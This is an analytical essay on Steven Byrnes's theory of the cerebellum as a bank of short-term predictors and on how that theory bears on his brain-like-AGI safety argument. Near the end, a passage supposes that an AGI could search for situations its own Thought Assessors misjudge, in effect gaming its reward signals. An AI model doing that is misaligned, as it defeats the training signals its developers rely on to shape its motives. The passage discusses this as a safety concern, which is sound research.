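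Byrnes infers that evolution probably used supervised learning wherever the right answer becomes available afterwards. Sometimes it never does, as when a mathematician's proof fails and no signal specifies what to write instead, so the mathematician has to keep trying. This is a reasonable argument about good design, but it is not evidence about the cerebellum, where recordings of reward signals in climbing fibers suggest that supervised learning and trial-and-error learning are less cleanly separated.

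### What counts as the right answer

Everything so far is compatible with the Marr–Albus–Ito theory, from which Byrnes takes the idea that the cerebellum does supervised learning. He adds a claim about the ground truth, the signal that the cerebellum learns from. He often came across the statement that cerebellar synapses change after a "motor error", but couldn't see how the cerebellum was supposed to determine what counts as one.

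Byrnes proposes that the cerebellum monitors signals elsewhere in the nervous system and learns to send the same signals to the same places earlier. For example, it can send a command before a neuron in the cortex does, or supply information about a limb's position before that information arrives from a nerve. The original signal then serves as the supervisor, so the cerebellum can learn without any evaluation of whether the movement was good.

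The benefit is speed. Signals from the limbs travel a long way, and signals in the cortex pass through several stages of processing. The cerebellum would make up for some of this delay, but would occasionally make mistakes.

Bouvier, Aljadeff and colleagues, in *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* (2018), also argue that the standard theory cannot explain how an evaluation of a whole movement becomes a separate error signal for each cell. They propose something closer to trial and error, in which spontaneous climbing fiber activity slightly disturbs a movement and the circuit learns from how the error changes. Byrnes avoids the problem by giving each predictor its own signal to copy. But his complaint is less fair to Ito's work on eye movements, which identified a specific error signal, retinal slip.

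Byrnes estimates that the human cerebellum has about 300,000 short-term predictors. He divided a published count of 15 million Purkinje cells by 50, the approximate number that share a supervisor and pool their output. The 50 comes from mice, and he guessed that it also applies to humans. Groups of 100 would give 150,000 predictors, while the number could be higher than 300,000 if branches of a single human Purkinje cell can learn separately. His theory only requires the number to be large, because he thinks it would be useful for a great many signals to arrive early.

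### From "accelerator" to "memoization"

In the 2020 post, Byrnes explored six toy models of how a supervised learner might interact with the rest of the brain. In the fourth, "the accelerator", the cerebellum monitors neurons in the cortex, predicts the command the cortex is about to send and sends it first. He thought the cerebellum could do this because its algorithm is simpler than the cortex's, closer to looking up an answer in a table. In the last two models, he applied the accelerator to coordinating movements and, more tentatively, to thought, where the cerebellum would speed up signals between parts of the cortex.

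He noted two drawbacks. The cerebellum will sometimes make wrong predictions, and because the cortex keeps learning, the cerebellum is always copying a slightly outdated version of it.

The accelerator also makes the wiring easier. Normally the genome has to match each supervisor to the right output, for example by pairing irritation of the eye with the command to blink. With an accelerator, any output line from the cortex can be paired with any muscle, because the cortex has to learn what each of its outputs does anyway.

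At first, Byrnes also thought the cerebellum could learn by itself to duck at a warning shout. In June 2021 he decided that he had overestimated what it could do. He suggested instead that the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional learning, learns to duck first but usually acts too slowly, and that the cerebellum then speeds up the amygdala's commands.

A month later, in *How is low-latency phasic dopamine so fast?*, Byrnes compared the cerebellum to "a giant memoization system". In programming, memoization means storing the results of a calculation so that the computer doesn't have to repeat it. The post used this idea to explain how dopamine neurons respond so quickly. When an animal has learned that a flash of light precedes a reward, its dopamine neurons respond to the flash within 70 to 100 milliseconds. Responses in the amygdala take 100 to 200 milliseconds, which seems too slow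 to cause the dopamine response. Byrnes suggested that the amygdala learns the connection first and the cerebellum then learns to send the amygdala's signal faster.

This predicts that early in training, after the amygdala has learned but before the cerebellum has, the dopamine response to the light should come later than it eventually will. Byrnes thought the data to test this probably existed, but published the prediction without checking. A shift to earlier responses would support his model only weakly, since responses might speed up during learning for other reasons. A better test would be to silence the cerebellum in a trained animal and see whether the delay returns.

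By 2022, when Byrnes published the series, the theory covered signals from peripheral nerves as well as commands from inside the brain. In July 2024, he added references to two similar theories he had since found and a reply to an objection to one of them.

### How new is the idea?

Part of Byrnes's idea is already in Marr's 1969 paper, in which commands from the cerebrum drive the olive and the cerebellum learns to take over from them. But Marr wanted to explain how skills become automatic, whereas Byrnes wants to explain how signals arrive sooner, and he includes sensory signals.

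One of the theories Byrnes cites is in a 2006 paper by the computational neuroscientist Harri Valpola. A related paper from the same group, Lukka and Valpola's *Cerebellar control for coordination*, comes very close to Byrnes's proposal. It describes a cerebellum that associates a reflex with the states that came before it, then performs the reflex in advance when a similar state recurs, which is essentially the flinching example.

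Pihlaja and Valpola's *A model of cerebellar automation of voluntary basal-ganglia control* extends the idea to voluntary actions. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, first learn a rough way of acting by trial and error. The cerebellum receives their output as its teaching signal, learns to predict it and should eventually take over. This mechanism is the same as the accelerator, except for the source of the commands. Pihlaja and Valpola had begun to simulate it by balancing a pole on a moving cart, and described the first results as promising.

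Byrnes's other, better-known precedent is *Is the cerebellum a smith predictor?* (Miall, Weir and colleagues, 1993), which proposed that the cerebellum contains predictive models of the body that compensate for delay. *Internal models in the cerebellum* (Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, 1998) reviewed evidence that it predicts the consequences of actions in this way. The idea that the cerebellum predicts to overcome delay is mainstream, although Byrnes wondered why so few people treat a theory like his as a serious contender. His more distinctive claim is that the cerebellum does this for signals of almost any kind and sends each prediction wherever the original signal was going.

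### The dispute over the Smith predictor

A Smith predictor is a controller that uses a model to compensate for delay. Suppose someone wants a shower at 38 °C but the water takes five seconds to respond to the tap. If they keep turning the tap until the water feels right, they will overshoot. A Smith predictor instead estimates the result of its latest adjustment immediately:

estimate = current prediction + (delayed feedback − delayed prediction)

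The current prediction is the temperature the present tap setting should produce. The delayed prediction is the temperature the setting from five seconds ago should have produced in the water now coming out. If the model predicts 38 °C for the present setting and 30 °C for the earlier one, and the water feels like 30 °C, the term in brackets is zero and the controller leaves the tap alone. If the water feels like 28 °C, the estimate is 38 + (28 − 30) = 36 °C, and the controller turns the tap up a little.

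Porrill, Dean and Anderson (2013), in *Adaptive filters and internal models*, argue that the cerebellum could not easily learn to do this. To train the model that produces the current prediction, the circuit would have to compare that prediction with undelayed feedback, but all feedback in the body is delayed. The design also needs a separate model of the delay, and no natural signal would show how much of an error comes from each model.

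A late teaching signal can make the error appear to have the opposite sign, so that the weights change in the wrong direction. Porrill and colleagues calculate that, for a signal that rises and falls f times a second, learning is stable only if the teaching signal arrives less than a quarter of a cycle late, or 1/(4f) seconds. At one cycle a second, the limit is 250 milliseconds.

They mention a partial solution, in which the synapse keeps a trace of its recent activity so that a late signal still changes the right synapses. They object that such a trace covers only delays of up to perhaps 200 milliseconds. Byrnes replies that 200 milliseconds is long enough for a signal to arrive from the toes, and that later experiments suggest it was never a hard limit. The trace of about 120 milliseconds that experimenters found in the flocculus supports his main point that synapses can allow for a known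 delay, but his own example of 0.3 seconds would need a longer trace.

Byrnes also considers the two separate models unnecessary. A circuit can learn to anticipate a signal without distinguishing whether the wait is due to the mechanics of the arm or the length of a nerve. This is a good answer to the objection about dividing up the error. However, a Smith predictor's guarantee of stability depends on accurate models of both the body and the delay, so it doesn't apply to Byrnes's simpler circuit. Porrill and colleagues disagree with Byrnes less than it seems. They think it plausible that the cerebellum learns to do the job of a Smith predictor, and mainly doubt that it contains the separate parts.

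A more serious challenge to Byrnes is their argument that the same cerebellar circuit can do different jobs depending on its connections. For example, it could predict the sensations an animal's own movements will cause, so that the brain can subtract them and notice what comes from outside. This may be why people find it hard to tickle themselves. Here the brain uses the prediction to cancel a signal, whereas in Byrnes's theory it uses the prediction in place of the signal. In late 2020 Byrnes suggested that circuits like those of the cerebellum might filter out predictable input, so he could accept both functions, but then sending signals early would be only one of the things the cerebellum does.

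### When the output changes the signal

A reader of the series asked how the theory accounts for feedback loops, in which the early signal affects the signal it was meant to predict. If the cerebellum sends a command 0.3 seconds early and the resulting movement changes the cortex's plan within 0.2 seconds, the cortex may never send the predicted command, and a useful prediction would count as a mistake. The reader wondered whether the cerebellum's lookahead must always be shorter than the fastest feedback loop, and if so, how the cerebellum determines that limit.

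Byrnes had been assuming that the cerebellum looks ahead by less. He thought the nervous system has enough delay for the cerebellum to remove some of it safely. He suggested that the genome might set a suitable interval for each signal, or that the interval might grow by a millisecond at a time while the predictions are accurate and shrink when they fail. He called this "idle speculation" and couldn't immediately think of evidence about the cerebellum that would settle it.

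Byrnes had noticed a related puzzle in 2020. If someone ducks at a shout and the ball misses, was the prediction of a blow wrong? In the worked example, the missing blow would reduce the weight of the shout from 0.75 to 0.375, so the person would gradually unlearn ducking even though it works. Byrnes preferred to call the supervisor a "shoulda" signal because it indicates what the person should have done. That defines the signal but doesn't explain how the brain could produce it when no blow arrives. His 2021 revision is better because the cerebellum learns from the amygdala's slower command to duck, which presumably still comes after a successful duck, but the same problem then arises for the amygdala.

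The vestibulo-ocular reflex is a well-studied example of this difficulty. In Ito's theory, learning stops when the retinal slip disappears, and the correction stays. A circuit that only learned to predict the slip would lose the correction once the slip was gone. Byrnes's theory therefore needs a different supervisor for this reflex, or an error signal like Ito's. Conditioned blinks fit Byrnes's theory much better, because the air puff comes whether or not the animal has closed its eye.

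Byrnes presents the theory as just an idea and has not simulated it. Simulations would be especially useful for feedback loops, because it is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether a circuit that acts on its own predictions will settle or oscillate. Lukka and Valpola describe a cerebellum that learns to be a stable controller, but only if the reflexes and learning rates are suitably chosen.

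## Where does the cerebellum fit among the brain's learning algorithms, and does the safety argument need it?

In 1999 and 2000, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that three large parts of the brain each specialize in one kind of learning. The cerebellum does supervised learning from the errors that climbing fibers carry. The basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, with dopamine as the reward signal. The cerebral cortex does unsupervised learning, finding patterns in its input without a right answer or a score to guide it.

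In Doya's scheme, any task can draw on all three kinds of learning. The cortex represents the situation, the basal ganglia evaluate which action would be best, and the cerebellum predicts what the action will do. The older view that the cerebellum and basal ganglia exist to control movement made it hard to explain why both also take part in thinking.

Caligiore and colleagues argued in 2019 that these regions depend on each other too much to be understood as three separate learners. Chemicals such as dopamine act widely across the brain, and a change in one region alters what the others learn from.

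Tadashi Yamazaki and William Lennon made a more direct challenge in the same year by proposing that the cerebellum itself does reinforcement learning, with climbing fibers carrying an evaluation of the outcome. In simple simulations, their circuit learned conditioned blinks and balanced a pole on a cart. Reward signals in climbing fibers make this plausible for some zones of the cerebellum. But the supervised account still has strong support for eye movements and conditioned blinks, so Doya's scheme seems a fair first approximation.

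### Learning and steering

Byrnes classifies brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, which puts all three of Doya's learners mostly in the same group. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he estimates that the cortex, striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia), amygdala and hippocampus make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. Together, these regions form his Learning Subsystem. The hypothalamus and brainstem form most of the Steering Subsystem.

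A region that learns from scratch can still have plenty of innate structure, including its learning rules and large-scale wiring. A region can also change with experience without learning from scratch. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. The circuit works like a counter with one adjustable number, and it is useful from the start.

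The Steering Subsystem can act without any learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run. The Steering Subsystem also sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem. According to Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, differences in these signals are largely why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, and a human's rewards high social status.

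| Region | Doya | Byrnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebellum | Supervised learning | Learning Subsystem: supervised learning, taught by climbing fibers |
| Striatum | Reinforcement learning | Learning Subsystem: supervised predictions, taught by dopamine, some of which serve reinforcement learning |
| Cortex | Unsupervised learning | Learning Subsystem: prediction of sensory input, plus reinforcement learning of thoughts and actions |
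| Amygdala | Not covered | Learning Subsystem: largely supervised learning, taught by dopamine |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Not covered | Steering Subsystem: mostly innate |

Byrnes and Doya disagree less about the striatum than the table suggests. Many reinforcement learners include a "critic", which predicts how well things will go and then receives a signal for what it should have predicted, so the critic is a supervised learner inside a reinforcement learner.

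### Supervised learning taught by dopamine

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes proposed that dopamine carries different information to different brain regions. He compared these signals to the feedback a teacher could give on a multiple-choice test. An overall grade is like the familiar reward signal. A grade for each page is like a reward for one subsystem, such as the dopamine signals to a songbird's vocal circuits that reflect how well it sang. The correct answer to a question is like a supervisory signal. Byrnes thought the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex and striatum receive supervisory signals and use them to learn when to flinch, sweat or raise the heart rate.

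He later warned that the post has important errors, mostly about anatomy. He now places most of these predictors in an extended striatum that includes part of the amygdala, though he thinks some parts of the cortex do a similar job.

The evidence in mammals is indirect. One study found five regions where dopamine rises after something unpleasant, and Byrnes had assigned four of them to supervised learning. A signal meaning "you should have frozen" would produce this pattern, but so would one that only marks events as important.

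Byrnes found much clearer evidence in fruit flies. In a structure called the mushroom body, many small cells recode odors and other inputs, much as granule cells do in the cerebellum. Each output neuron has more or less its own dopamine teaching signal. Byrnes thinks the mushroom body may share an ancestor with part of the mammalian forebrain, but that its resemblance to the cerebellum arose independently. If so, this design evolved more than once, which supports his view that it is useful.

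### From short predictions to long ones

A short-term predictor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, but an animal benefits from producing digestive enzymes well before a meal. Byrnes proposes using the predictor's own output as its supervisory signal most of the time. Hardwired circuits in the Steering Subsystem override that signal when better information is available, for example when food reaches the mouth, or when the animal has been producing enzymes for a long time and no food has come.

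Let p be the prediction at one moment, p′ the prediction a moment later, and g the true answer that an override supplies. The error that trains the predictor is

p′ − p without an override

g − p with an override

While the situation stays the same, p′ equals p and the algorithm learns nothing until an override comes. When the situation changes, the later, better-informed prediction corrects the earlier one, as in temporal-difference learning. The usual version of temporal-difference learning adds each reward to the later prediction, so it learns to predict the total of future rewards. Byrnes's version learns to predict the next override, however far off it is. He thinks this is closer to what brains do, because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20.

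The circuit can predict minutes ahead because part of the context often stays the same for that long. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater has the sweater in mind the whole way. When the warmth arrives, the correction links it to that idea. The next time they think of the sweater, the circuit predicts warmth right away.

Byrnes has not simulated this circuit. A reader pointed out that a self-supervised predictor looking 0.3 seconds ahead would also have zero error if its output oscillated with a period of 0.3 seconds. Byrnes replied that a fixed context should produce a fixed output, because the weights change slowly. The reader answered that real neurons can fire rhythmically when their input is constant. This seems a fair reason to simulate the circuit.

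### How predictions become motives

Byrnes thinks the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that they take their context from whatever the cortex is doing, including imagining and planning. For example, salt on the tongue trains one of them to predict the taste of salt. Some of the cortical neurons that are active when a person eats something salty are also active when they only imagine eating it, so the predictor fires then too.

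Innate circuits can't respond to a thought about pretzels directly, for the same reason that the genome can't connect a flinch to the thought of playing golf. But they can respond to a fixed list of predictions about salt, pain, warmth and so on. The Steering Subsystem uses this list and the state of the body to evaluate how good the thought is. Good thoughts persist and can lead to action, while the cortex drops bad ones and tries something else.

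A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows why the body's state matters. Rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they avoided the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, though they had never tasted salt while short of it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes offers an explanation of both this result and one that seems to contradict it, in which thirsty rats did not act as if they knew sugar water would be especially satisfying until they had tried it while thirsty. The salt result fits his model well, because an innate circuit that detects a need for salt could immediately reverse the value of a learned prediction. The sugar result shows that brains don't always update values this way.

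Byrnes bases his safety argument on this picture. In a brain-like AGI, the concepts people care about, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, would be unlabeled somewhere inside a huge learned model, so programmers couldn't simply write code that makes the system want one of them. They could write its equivalent of the Steering Subsystem, so the system's motives would depend on their choice of reward and supervisory signals and on what it learned. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announced the January 2026 revision, makes the design of reward functions central to the series.

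Human-like motives would not come automatically with intelligence. Byrnes points out that some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, which suggests general intelligence doesn't require them. He expects that developers will, by default, install other drives, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. A drive to do what a human supervisor wants might be safer, but he says nobody knows how to build one.

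Supervisory signals don't guarantee that a predictor will stay accurate, either. In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, Byrnes describes someone who enjoys being scared and watches the same horror film repeatedly. The amygdala learns that the film isn't dangerous, so the film stops being frightening. The person still wants the thrill, so the cortex finds another film that the amygdala hasn't learned about, in effect searching for inputs that fool a supervised learner. An AGI with the same arrangement could have a similar incentive to look for situations that its own assessors misjudge, and a capable planner might find them faster than the assessors could learn.

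None of these steps uses the cerebellum. Byrnes puts the Thought Assessors mainly in the striatum and amygdala. But his broader argument does use the cerebellum in two places.

### Does random wiring imply learning from scratch?

Byrnes first uses the cerebellum as evidence that large parts of the brain learn from scratch. He argues that the wiring of granule cells is random at a small scale, so the genome can't determine what any one cell will respond to. A Purkinje cell then can't use the granule cells' signals until it has learned what they mean. Evolution couldn't solve this by adjusting the initial strengths of the synapses, because the random wiring leaves no way to specify in advance which ones to adjust.

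Byrnes has three reasons for believing that the wiring is random. Random mixing would work well for separating patterns. Genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in the mushroom body. The genome is also too small to specify every connection. Storing one yes-or-no choice for each of 50 billion granule cells would take about 6 gigabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte.

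The argument from size rules out an arbitrary list of connections, but a short genetic rule can still produce a lot of regular wiring. Nguyen and colleagues found that the wiring they mapped in mice was more selective than random wiring would be. Mossy fibers also contact the cerebellar nuclei directly, bypassing the granule cells, and innate connections there could do something useful before any learning. Byrnes acknowledged a similar possibility in flies, where some output neurons of the mushroom body receive signals that probably haven't gone through random recoding. Random wiring is therefore good evidence that Purkinje cells must learn to use granule cell signals, but weaker evidence that the whole cerebellum is useless at first.

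Byrnes extends the argument to the cortex, where many areas have granule cells in an input layer. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. The commenter argued that nearby cells in the sensory cortex tend to have similar functions, so evolution could use a whole group of neighboring cells even if their individual connections were random. The commenter added that connections between cortical layers are not random, and that animals raised with their eyelids shut still have cortical neurons tuned to edges at particular angles.

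Byrnes asked whether that tuning would appear without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before the eyes open. He thinks these waves may act as practice data, so an animal that has never seen anything may already have learned a lot. The commenter replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. This somewhat supports Byrnes's idea, but the cortex might need the waves to grow normally without learning from them.

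Byrnes also argued that learning from scratch is compatible with strong innate biases. For example, an image-recognition network can start with random weights and still have an architecture that biases it toward local patterns. The commenter eventually agreed that a program that learned from scratch could work much like the cortex, but still doubted that real brains start with random weights. The inference from pattern separation seems reasonable for cerebellar cortex but doubtful for cerebral cortex, which matters far more to Byrnes's safety argument. For cerebral cortex, he relies more on other evidence, especially how much the hypothesis has helped him explain.

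### Living without a cerebellum

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes says that adults can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum, so his big picture should hold even if he is "totally wrong about the cerebellum".

A few people are born without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. According to Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?*, they learn to move and speak late, have wobbly limbs and unusual pronunciation, and have mild to moderate intellectual disability, but many have lived independently and worked. Yu and colleagues described one such patient in 2015, a 24-year-old woman in China. She didn't speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven, and she had never run or jumped. She was married and had a daughter by the time doctors discovered the cause.

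A post from Oxford University Press (2016) also notes that damage to the cerebellum often has subtle effects. It attributes this to the cerebellum acting as an adaptive filter that improves many kinds of processing in the rest of the brain.

Byrnes has his facts broadly right, but survival without a structure doesn't show that the structure is unimportant. *The Cerebellum Beyond Motor Control* makes this objection with the case of EG, a lawyer born without a left temporal lobe, an area normally central to language. She scored in the 98th percentile for vocabulary and learned Russian as an adult. Her right temporal lobe had taken over, so her abilities don't show that the left one is normally unimportant for language.

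The comparison is imperfect, because EG had a second temporal lobe and people with agenesis have no second cerebellum. Any regions that compensate must use different circuits, which makes agenesis stronger evidence that a brain can manage without the cerebellum's particular algorithm. It is still weak evidence about what the cerebellum does in people who have one.

Samuel Wang and colleagues argued in 2014 that the cerebellum helps shape the developing cortex, and that damage to it around birth can do more lasting harm to thinking and social behavior than damage in adulthood. Byrnes's theory allows for some effect on thought, since he suggested that the cerebellum speeds up signals between parts of the cortex. But if its main effect is to guide how the cortex develops, "sends signals early" is an incomplete description of what it does.

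The cerebellum may also affect motivation more directly. Carta and colleagues reported in 2019 that the mouse cerebellum connects directly to a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons, and that mice find stimulation of this pathway rewarding. Byrnes's account of fast dopamine responses is compatible with such a pathway if it only speeds up judgments that other regions make. If the cerebellum makes judgments of its own, he would have to add it to his account of motivation.

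These cases support the conclusion he needs for his safety argument, that the basic mechanisms of human motivation can work without a cerebellum, because people without one have goals, form attachments and make plans. They give less support to his suggestion that the whole cerebellum is optional for AGI. If its absence causes intellectual disability, it probably contributes something to intelligence, even if engineers could get the same benefit another way.

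### What an error would change

The consequences depend on which claim about the cerebellum is wrong.

| If this turns out to be true | What Byrnes would lose | What would survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cerebellum doesn't mainly send other signals early | His own theory of its purpose | The cerebellum as an example of supervised learning |
| Climbing fibers mostly carry rewards | His first example of a short-term predictor | The cerebellum's place in the Learning Subsystem |
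| The cerebellum is useful before it learns | About 10% of the brain from the Learning Subsystem, and his clearest mammalian case for the argument from random wiring | His separate arguments about the cortex and striatum |
| The cerebellum makes its own judgments of value | A complete account of human motivation | The dependence of motives on training signals |

An error about the cortex would matter more, because if evolution could install a specific concept there and attach a motive to it, programmers might be able to do something similar. Byrnes says a modest amount of innate structure would matter less, because the brain would still need a learning algorithm and signals to train it, and the genome still couldn't rely on any particular neuron to keep its initial meaning.

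The safety argument also depends heavily on the claim that dopamine teaches supervised predictors in mammals, because those predictors connect learned thoughts to innate judgments. The cerebellum supports this claim by analogy, since it shows that mammalian brains can build a circuit in which a dedicated signal teaches cells to respond in advance. But evidence that the striatum and amygdala contain such circuits has to come from those regions.
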